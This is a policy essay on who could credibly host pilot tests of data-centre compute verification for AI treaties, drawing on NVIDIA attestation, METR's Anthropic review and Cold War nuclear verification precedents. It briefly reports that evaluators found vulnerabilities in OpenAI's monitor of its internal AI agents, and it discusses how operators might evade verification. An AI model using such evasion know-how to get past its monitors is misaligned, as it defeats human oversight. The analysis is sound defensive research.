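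A chip maker can't be the only judge of a pilot meant to convince a rival state, because its own government could force it to misreport the result. NVIDIA's engineers would announce a pass if the system were sound or if their government had told them to hide a flaw, so a sceptic who can't tell which is true learns little from the announcement. Even complete honesty on the company's part wouldn't remove this doubt, which is about what its government could make it do.

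The earlier Bayes example can put a rough limit on the value of attestation. Let *c* be the sceptic's probability that the chip maker would help to hide a violation, and suppose that its help always works. If an operator that cheats without this help gets a clean report with probability *b*₀, the overall probability that a cheat gets one is

*b* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*₀.

With *c* at 0.5 and *b*₀ at 0.2, *b* is 0.6. Suppose a sceptic is initially 50 per cent confident that an operator is honest, and expects an honest operator to get a clean report nine times in ten. A clean report raises that confidence to 60 per cent. Better red-teaming of the chip can reduce *b*₀, but even at zero the sceptic reaches only 64 per cent, because the remaining doubt is about the manufacturer and red-teaming will not remove it.

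Baker and colleagues plan for a worst case, and many pilots have an easier task. If an American regulator wants to check an American AI company, NVIDIA's government is on the regulator's side. NVIDIA would still be a poor judge because it sells chips to the company under test, but the regulator could trust its signatures much more than the Chinese government could.

### Equipment outside the chip

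The main response to this problem is to add equipment that the chip maker did not build. Baker and colleagues describe two layers of such equipment. The first is network taps, whose records the verifier compares with the declared work. The second is sensors, such as power meters, which help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Both sides would examine the devices before installation, and some versions could be fitted to chips already in use.

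Suppose an honest operator passes the meter's check with probability 0.9, a cheat passes with probability 0.2, and the chip maker has no influence over the result. A pass from the meter alone raises the same sceptic's belief from 50 to 82 per cent. If the operator also produces a clean attestation report, and the two checks are independent, the belief rises to about 87 per cent, so most of the increase in this example comes from the meter.

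Even with these devices, the verifier still relies partly on the manufacturer. To interpret a power reading, the verifier must know how much computing a chip can do with a given amount of electricity. If the manufacturer's documents understated the chip's top speed by a tenth, an operator could use the difference for undeclared work. The verifier should therefore buy some of the same chips through an ordinary dealer, without telling the manufacturer what they are for, and measure them.

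Taps also have limits, since the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip. The sensor approach would probably require analysis on a separate cluster that both sides trust. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around both the chip-based and the external layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

The chip itself may also become a little easier to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs for its security features, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design. These measures would help with the startup circuits and the search for hidden modes, but chip makers would have to adopt the designs, and someone would still have to guard the signing keys.

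### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA has built a verification tool, under pressure from Washington to stop smugglers from taking its chips to China. Data centre operators install the software, which became public in December 2025, to monitor the condition of their chips, and it can also estimate where the chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* explains that the software does this using the chips' communication with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based location services.

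The method uses the time a chip takes to reply to a server to limit how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method is precise enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres apart, but not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

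Someone could cheat by placing another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. The chip has to sign its reply to prevent this, so the location check has all the trust problems of attestation. NVIDIA planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations.

NVIDIA's tracking software is optional, as Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) notes, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. That matters less in a pilot, where the prover has agreed to cooperate. NVIDIA's control of the timing servers is a bigger problem. In a joint test, each side could run its own servers and compare the results, since signal travel time limits how far away a chip can be regardless of who runs the servers. Location is also only a small part of what a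 verifier needs, because it doesn't show whether a chip is training a model.

NVIDIA denies that it can disable its chips remotely. "There is no kill switch," it told CNBC in a statement that Vietnam Star also carried, adding that the new software doesn't give NVIDIA or anyone else that ability. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that NVIDIA presents the software mainly as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* calls it unclear whether NVIDIA could remotely disable hardware in a prohibited region.

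This position helps pilots because a foreign operator might accept a tool that can only report, but would have good reason to refuse one that could also shut down its data centre. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that combine verification and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty. However, NVIDIA signs its own firmware, so a verifier would need to inspect later updates as well as the version NVIDIA described in its assurance.

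### The Chinese backdoor dispute

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to answer questions about the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The Decoder's *NVIDIA develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the regulator asked whether NVIDIA's products contained backdoors that could give the United States access. NVIDIA strongly denied that they did. The summons is not evidence that a backdoor exists. Software experts told Reuters that a chip maker can verify a chip's location without weakening its security.

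The experts may well be right, but Beijing can't check the denial. To establish that a chip has no hidden function, an inspector would have to examine its firmware and circuits, including parts that NVIDIA regards as trade secrets. Washington's reasons for wanting location checks gave Chinese officials grounds for suspicion before they looked at any code, and they would probably be just as suspicious of a verification feature from NVIDIA.

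By November 2026 the commercial relationship had weakened too, with few Chinese orders for the H200. Chinese chip makers gain customers when buyers distrust NVIDIA, so they have little reason to help settle the dispute.

An American verifier would have to trust Huawei at the same five steps where a Chinese verifier has to trust NVIDIA. Huawei designs AI chips, runs a cloud service and develops its own models, so one company could be three of the four parties that might collude. The United States has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019, and American engineers might need a licence even to discuss the firmware. No Chinese chip maker seems to have publicly offered its hardware for a joint verification pilot.

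Each country would probably reject the other's chip makers as judges, but a single trial could still include chips from both. The suggested exchange of power readings between AISI and a Chinese institute would need no signing keys and very little documentation from the chip makers.

### METR at Anthropic

AI developers have started to give outsiders access, though so far mainly to study models and research. The most detailed example involves METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute,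 staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

In October Anthropic announced what it called employee-like access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, and could use internal tools. Anthropic says that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders read the material and share their conclusions.

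METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.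 An outsider with only the public version would have had much less reason to think so.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that the report had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

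The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. On 4 December the company refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that withholding material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. A rival government would have little chance of seeing evidence that the company withheld from a committee of a friendly parliament.

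Anthropic's reason is serious, because a description of a better training method could help every competitor. It applies much less to a verification pilot, because a rival could not learn how to train a model from the red team's success rate, the number of false alarms or the burden on the service. The host should agree before the test not to redact these figures, and the contract could copy METR's right to disclose other redactions.

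Another part of the assessment was closer to verification. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A pilot would test very similar claims, and here the company being checked was able to end the check. Having the host commit at the start to the whole series of tests would guard against this.

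METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the process and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was right to disclose this, but such conflicts will happen again in a field this small. Pilots need the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend, even if they make hiring harder.

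METR's security arrangements are worth copying. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by a code name. A company would have less reason to keep out a red team that could show it already worked this way.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to show them how a system works and tell them where it is weak. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

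On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

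The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell which account is correct without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about secrets, and a good motive would not excuse every disclosure. But even if OpenAI is entirely right, its other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and staff interviews as two separate layers of verification, partly because both need little new technology. Those layers will be weak if employees don't know what they may say.

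A pilot's contract can deal with much of this. It should name the employees who will work with the verifier and list the subjects they can discuss freely. Those employees also need a fast way to find out whether they can discuss anything else. If the company wants to discipline one of them over contact with the verifier, someone outside the company should review the case first.

### The White House accord

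On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump, promising that their companies would work with outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

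The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the text closely. This covers how models behave, including whether they break into other systems, but not what a data centre's chips are doing. The reported terms also don't specify who chooses and pays the auditor, or whether the findings will be public. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these omissions matter.

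The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The signatories accepted that the measures might later become law. For now, a company that ended an auditor's access after a bad result would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

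A funder could still ask a signatory to extend the accord's third layer to one section of a data centre, with a power meter that the signatory did not build and a red team that it did not choose. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, so at least one signatory has connected the promise with a real arrangement. IFP's proposed consortium could help negotiate the extension, and donated hardware might make it cheaper, but a written right to publish would still be needed.

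The funder would also need to find out who controls the building. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud operators, did not sign the accord. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so it could agree to a verifier's visit but be unable to let the verifier open a server cabinet. For a pilot on rented chips, the cloud operator also has to sign the contract, and other tenants on the same equipment may have to agree to the network taps.

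## Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms as hosts

A university or nonprofit usually doesn't sell chips or negotiate treaties, so people who would distrust a chip maker or a government agency may accept it as a host, but it has far less money and hardware than either. Two trials from the 1980s are the best evidence of what such groups can do. In both, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on nuclear verification that their governments were not yet testing together.

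### Seismic stations near the test sites

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that nobody could reliably verify a ban on underground tests. On 28 May 1986, NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first-year cost at $2.4 million.

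American researchers established the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, just six weeks after the signing (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). They began with portable instruments and later put better ones in boreholes 100 metres deep.

In the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests, the Americans could not enter the test site, but their hosts gave them geological data and let them choose where to put the monitoring stations, 200 to 300 kilometres away (Amramina and Pilipenko, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, 2018). Americans staffed one station and Soviets the other two. In February 1987, when the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days (The Press, *Soviets to resume N-testing*, 1987). The host of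 an AI pilot could likewise order a power meter switched off just before a training run, so the contract should count any unexplained gap in the readings as a failed test.

The United States was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists see the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred cable method. The Soviet seismologists had to choose their sites using documents from their American colleagues. The Nevada stations did not start work until 1988.

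Both governments had more control over this "non-government" project than the name suggests. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved it on 9 July, the day the first station went up. Its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also put the physicist Evgeny Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the party's propaganda department to promote the work. In the United States, NRDC needed permission to ship the seismometers and to use federal land in Nevada. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, recall that NRDC's chairman had contacts in the Reagan administration who helped speed up the permissions.

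The scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes in both countries to calibrate the stations. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations could detect an explosion of about 10 tonnes at a test site and locate it to within 3 to 5 kilometres. The treaty limit was 150,000 tonnes. The scientists also confirmed that seismic waves fade less in Kazakhstan's rock than in Nevada's, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked more than twice as large as an equal one in Nevada. This helped explain why American officials had accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit.

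Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed specialists who had taken part and found that they already knew most of the results. The project had more effect on politicians. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram to the House of Representatives, which voted to stop paying for tests above one kiloton for a year. Negotiators for the House and Senate then dropped the measure, and Congress did not force a halt to American testing until 1992. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the stations with reviving support for a ban, but they helped to organise the project, and many other things could have influenced Congress over those six years.

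The effect on official verification is easier to trace. In April 1988 a programme with US government money took over the American side of the work, as NRDC had wanted from the start. By 1990 the new verification rules named three Soviet stations that the United States could use to measure explosions. The joint project had already set up two of them, at Arti and Obninsk. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who led the project, pointed out to a Senate committee that the whole network cost a fraction as much for a year as a single measurement with the cable (*Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, 1990).

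### A warhead on the Black Sea

The two governments also disagreed about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit them, and the United States replied that nobody could verify a limit. At a summit in December 1987, they promised to run joint experiments on the problem. When none followed, Cochran and Velikhov organised their own.

On 5 July 1989, five American physicists took a precise radiation detector aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy had removed all but one of its missiles, and that one carried a nuclear warhead. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise detector so close to a warhead. The chief Soviet weapons designer objected, and Gorbachev reportedly overruled him.

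The terms kept changing until the last moment. A month before, the Soviets had said that the Americans would have to stay five metres away, but on the day they let the team place its detector on the launcher, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. According to Cochran's later account, also called *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), he learned only the evening before that recording time would be limited to 10 minutes. A KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. The Americans added periods for "setup and calibration" and collected about 24 minutes of data.

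The extra minutes improved the measurement, but an AI company that caught a verifier recording past the agreed time would probably end the pilot. It would be safer to build the limit into the equipment, for example with a meter that stops automatically.

The American detector found uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet helicopter carrying neutron detectors picked up the warhead from as far as 76 metres, while two other Soviet instruments failed to find it. The scientists agreed that shielding could hide a warhead from all these methods, and that one stored near a ship's reactor would be very hard to detect. A foreign academic partner may also bring its government's intelligence equipment. Cochran later heard at the institute that built the helicopter system that it had previously been used to spy on American warships.

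The physicists concluded that their readings revealed nothing important about the warhead's design, but they were not in the best position to judge. Cochran was told that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later compared the readings with a library of American designs and worked out the warhead's general type. Cochran doubts that this harmed the Soviet Union, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed the claim that such measurements are harmless. Similarly, a university might publish detailed power readings from a company's AI cluster in good faith, and a rival developer could compare them with records of its own training runs and learn much more than the university expected. Unless the cluster ran only public models, someone who has such records should try this comparison before the readings are published.

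The experiment had little visible effect on policy. The US government had opposed it because the Navy did not want Soviet inspectors to ask for the same access to American ships (Cochran, *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, 1989). Afterwards Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both sides store their ships' tactical warheads on land. Powell declined in December 1989, partly on the grounds that nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, when the political situation had changed but the detectors had not, President Bush and then Gorbachev each promised almost exactly that, with no joint verification. Researchers can still use the experiment's gamma-ray reading, which is the only unclassified one of a real warhead.

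NRDC also had a stake in the results because it wanted a test ban. According to its status report, the seismic project was meant to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to such a ban. Some of the nonprofits now working on AI verification want governments to slow AI development. They are as likely as a company to hope that the equipment passes its tests, so they too need an outside evaluator.

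### University consortia and the weapons agency's money

American universities do a great deal of nuclear verification research with money from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories. In 2014 the NNSA gave $25 million to a consortium of 13 universities and eight national laboratories, led by the University of Michigan (Associated Press, 2014). The members included MIT, Princeton, Columbia and Los Alamos, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant to Improve Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology*. Michigan won another $25 million in 2019, with 14 universities and 13 laboratories.

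Other consortia receive similar amounts. One led by the University of California, Berkeley, includes nine universities and six laboratories and receives $25 million over five years. In June 2024 NNSA awarded two more up to $5 million a year each, also for five years (Nuclear News, *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia*, 2024). $5 million is half of what Congress allocated to CAISI for 2026. At the $350,000 per person that IFP assumes for CAISI, it would pay for 14 people, about the number of full-time engineers Milton counts in the whole field of AI verification.

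The consortia develop ways to detect secret weapons programmes and nuclear explosions, but their most measurable output is trained people. The University of Michigan's *Nuclear nonproliferation* (2019) expected at least 200 students to take part. AI verification has no comparable training programme. The field is short of engineers, so training them may be more useful than publishing another report.

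The announcements show no sign that NNSA has changed or blocked a university's findings, but press releases would be unlikely to mention such interference. NNSA's influence is clearer in the choice of topics and careers. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*, a page from a national laboratory, says the consortia aim to improve detection of foreign nuclear weapons programmes. NNSA describes the Berkeley group as a source of future NNSA employees and says it contributes to American "strategic deterrence". The group's members include the Air Force Institute of Technology.

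A Chinese official could reasonably regard a university consortium funded by an American weapons agency as a training school for the American weapons complex, even if its professors are free to publish anything. The official would probably trust its assessment of a verification tool little more than one from Los Alamos. An AI consortium that wants Chinese partners should therefore avoid money from weapons or intelligence agencies, even if the grant has no conditions. A consortium that only needs to train American engineers can accept such money.

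### What the AI groups have built

Amodo is the clearest example of a small engineering firm running its own pilot. It is building a recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, using network taps and a method called DiFR, which tolerates small numerical differences between a model's output and the re-run. Amodo is also working on power analysis, tap design, and memory wipes, which would clear any hidden program or model from a chip's memory. It describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no results. The H200 was a useful choice because Chinese buyers can obtain it under licence, so a Chinese university could in principle repeat the tests on the same type of chip.

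Most university work on verification is still theoretical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, has 27 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. It concludes that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They would need narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a jointly checked data centre like the one in Harack's proposal for confirming a prover's data. Nobody has built either at scale. The paper deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train large models across many small sites, which makes its conclusion more robust.

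The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has published Cankaya's design, in which the prover and verifier each supply their own computers. Cankaya asked readers to find mistakes in the design, which a company protecting a product might not have done. A pilot could test the design's two targets, which are that the equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and that installing it should take weeks or months.

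Cankaya also raises a problem well suited to a university. When a re-run does not match the log, the cause may be cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If a verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses them all, a cheat can always blame a malfunction. Somebody has to run honest workloads for months and publish how often each kind of fault occurs. This requires patience and open records more than intelligence gathering, and doctoral students could do much of it.

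### The Berkeley workshop

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for limits on AI development, held a two-day workshop on verification in Berkeley for about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed a first working system should combine equipment outside the chips, which operators can add to existing data centres, with a separate cluster that analyses the evidence and lets very little information out. They also thought that small demonstrations with ordinary commercial parts could come close to what a treaty would need. They disagreed on whether a working system would change any leader's mind.

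In a session on when and how to include Chinese researchers, participants found that mainland China has a young but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on verification for treaties. They were judging from California, and the report acknowledges that Chinese companies may be more worried than they say in public. Engineers at a Chinese chip maker or ministry could also be working on verification without publishing anything.

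If the finding is even roughly right, NRDC's 1986 project would be hard to repeat. NRDC found a partner with its own seismologists, and Velikhov was a close adviser to Gorbachev, whereas an AI nonprofit today would first have to help create its counterpart. It could start small by trying the suggested exchange of power readings with a Chinese university, which would gain some experience that its government might later want.

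### Money, attackers and locked doors

NRDC could afford its radiation detectors, which cost about $70,000, and the Soviet navy lent the warhead. A nonprofit running an AI pilot can likewise afford meters and taps, and perhaps a rack of chips. For realistic results, though, it will need a company or government to lend it a large cluster, the most expensive part of the pilot. Its independence will then depend on the terms of the loan contract.

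Neither a university nor a small firm can imitate an attack by a major power. The Berkeley participants warned that it is easy to underestimate what such a power can do, and Cankaya notes that it could rehearse on a secret copy of the equipment until the attack was reliable. A pass from a university red team is therefore weak evidence that equipment is sound, but a failure is much stronger evidence that it is not. In the earlier example, a pass from a red team that let through six unsound systems in ten raised a sceptic's confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent. A failure would lower it to 20 per cent, not far from the 11 per cent that would follow a failure against the demanding team. It makes sense to let students attack first and to bring in expensive experts only for equipment that survives.

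Physical security is a harder problem. Cankaya's design assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment, and that both sides know who has touched it. A pilot in a university building where students come and go would not test that part of the system. Renting a locked cage in a commercial data centre and keeping company secrets off the cluster would both help, but a funder should not expect a campus pilot to show that the guards can be trusted.

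Export controls and visa rules can stop a project that is otherwise ready. US export rules generally exempt research that is already public, so an open design avoids many of the problems of sharing knowledge with foreign nationals. The rules may still cover the chips and any unpublished firmware. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council had well-connected friends to help with its shipping permits, but it still could not get the Soviet seismologists to Nevada. A small group should ask for a government's written agreement before it buys equipment for a joint test.

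Small firms also have a commercial interest in the results. The few people who can build network taps for AI clusters are likely to be the ones who later sell them, so a rule that excluded them would leave almost nobody to do the work. A better rule would require someone else to repeat the result. A university could buy the parts itself, build the tap from Amodo's published design and attack it without Amodo's staff present. If the copy failed where the original had passed, the funder would learn at little cost that the original result might not be reliable.

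### When an open result is worth more

Two years after the official Soviet-American test of 1988, the US government still kept the results secret, although according to Cochran the Soviets did not object to releasing them. The Soviet government had its own readings from the test, but independent scientists and every other country had to rely on what the two governments said.

A state in that position has to consider whether the tester would hide a failure. Let *h* be its probability for this, and let *s* be the probability that an unsound system survives the secret test. As with a chip maker that might help a cheat, the chance that an unsound system gets a pass is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*. Let *o* be the chance that it survives a weaker, open test that anyone can repeat. If a sound system is equally likely to pass both, the open result is worth more when

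*h* > (*o* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If the secret test passes one unsound system in ten and the open test passes four in ten, the open result is more convincing to any state that puts the probability of a cover-up above one third. If Beijing puts that probability at one half, a secret pass raises its confidence that the system is sound from 50 to 62 per cent, and an open pass raises it to 69. If an American official puts the probability at one in ten, a secret pass is more convincing and raises the official's confidence to 83 per cent. As before, these numbers are only illustrative.

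The comparison assumes that the sceptical state can repeat the open test. It can if the test uses a power meter, a public model and a chip the state can buy, and if the university publishes its raw readings and failed attempts. But if the result depends on firmware that only NVIDIA can read, the state can't repeat the test. It would then have to trust an academic paper much as it would have to trust a government, and the paper's result would have been tested by a weaker red team.

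Publishing a result also lets others strengthen it with knowledge they keep secret. Livermore's scientists took a nonprofit's published readings and applied secret knowledge that the nonprofit did not have. A Chinese laboratory could likewise test a university's power readings against its own best methods for disguising a training run, without revealing those methods.

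## Neutral states and international bodies as hosts

A university can publish its readings, but only a state can issue visas, protect a data centre from foreign spies or promise a rival government that nobody will confiscate its equipment. The United States and China would each distrust a pilot on the other's territory, so one suggestion is to hold it in a third country or give it to an international agency. Arms control offers several precedents, although the third countries involved were not always neutral.

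### Four checks of neutrality

A country's legal status matters less to a pilot than whether either side could influence the result. A funder can check four things:

- alliances: does the country have a defence treaty with either side, host its troops or share intelligence with it?
- the origin of the chips: whose firmware and signing keys would a verifier have to trust, and whose export rules cover the hardware?
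- ownership of the data centre: who can order the operator to admit or remove someone?
- exposure to pressure: what could either side do to the country if it disliked the result, such as cutting off chips or raising tariffs?

A host country's alliances are harder to work around than distrust of the chips or the data centre's owner, because no contract can take a country out of an alliance. If a verifier distrusts the chips, the pilot can add power meters from another supplier, and a contract can limit what the owner may do.

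A host also does not need to be perfectly neutral. Suppose, as an invented example, that both governments start out 50 per cent confident that a system is sound, and the pilot uses the demanding red team from the earlier examples. If an American laboratory judges the result, and Beijing sees an even chance that it would hide a failure, a pass raises Washington's confidence to 82 per cent but Beijing's only to 60. If a third country judges instead, and Washington puts the chance of a cover-up at 5 per cent and Beijing at 30, a pass raises their confidence to 79 and 67 per cent. Beijing still suspects the third country, but the change of judge raises its confidence after a pass by 7 points and lowers Washington's by 3.

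### Pax Silica and its Chinese counterpart

Countries are finding it harder to avoid choosing a side. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and computing power. Ng's *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (2025) lists Singapore among the first seven countries to sign the group's declaration. The declaration is not binding. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes the group as a crucial part of an American strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China. Norway signed on 6 May, and the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as good for the country's security and economy. Switzerland had not joined by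 November.

China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. A month later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration or a related statement. The letter warned that they could not also join China's framework.

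Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said in September that the country had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Analysts warned that accepting could bring American technology sanctions (蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026)). Some later lists include Singapore as a member, so a funder should ask its government whether it has joined.

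A Chinese official could reasonably see membership of Pax Silica as a sign of which side a country would take in a dispute, even though membership does not commit the country to any position on verification. The group is also becoming more active. In November, ten of its members, including the United States and India, agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

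### Four possible host countries

| Country | Military ties | AI computing | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No alliance | Alps supercomputer, with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips | ETH Zurich, a public university |
| Singapore | No treaty alliance, but US forces use its bases | More than 70 data centres, and a national research cluster with about 320 NVIDIA H100 chips | Mostly private companies, many of them foreign |
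| Norway | Member of NATO | Olivia supercomputer, with about 300 GH200 chips, and plans for a far larger private site near Narvik | A state-owned company runs Olivia |
| UAE | Hosts US forces | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt | The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI and other American partners |

All four countries rely mainly on NVIDIA chips, so a Chinese verifier would still have to trust an American manufacturer if a pilot moved to any of them.

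Switzerland does best on the other checks. Its Alps supercomputer is large enough for a realistic trial, and Swiss universities have already used it to train a suitable language model, Apertus. They released the model in September 2025 with its weights, training code and details of its data, so a red team could repeat part of the training run and try to disguise it as inference without exposing trade secrets. The pilot would need a separate section of the machine, because scientists in many fields share the rest.

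Swiss neutrality has limits. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and in July 2026 it joined a partnership with NATO to buy ammunition (Swissinfo, *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact*, 2026). Switzerland is also exposed to US pressure. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have limited how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could buy, while exempting Norway. The US government withdrew the rule that May, but in August it imposed a 39 per cent tariff on many Swiss goods, which it later agreed to reduce.

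Singapore has shown that it can bring the right people together: in 2025 it hosted researchers from the United States, China and other countries, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. Persuading two governments to let engineers attack a server together would be much harder. Singapore is also a centre of the chip trade and has to convince Washington that restricted chips do not pass through it to China, which gives Washington influence over any pilot there.

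Norway's NATO membership makes it a poor choice for a pilot that has to convince Beijing. China has also put pressure on Norway before. It froze political relations for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which the government does not control, gave the 2010 peace prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Norway is a stronger candidate for a pilot among allies, partly because of its experience with nuclear verification.

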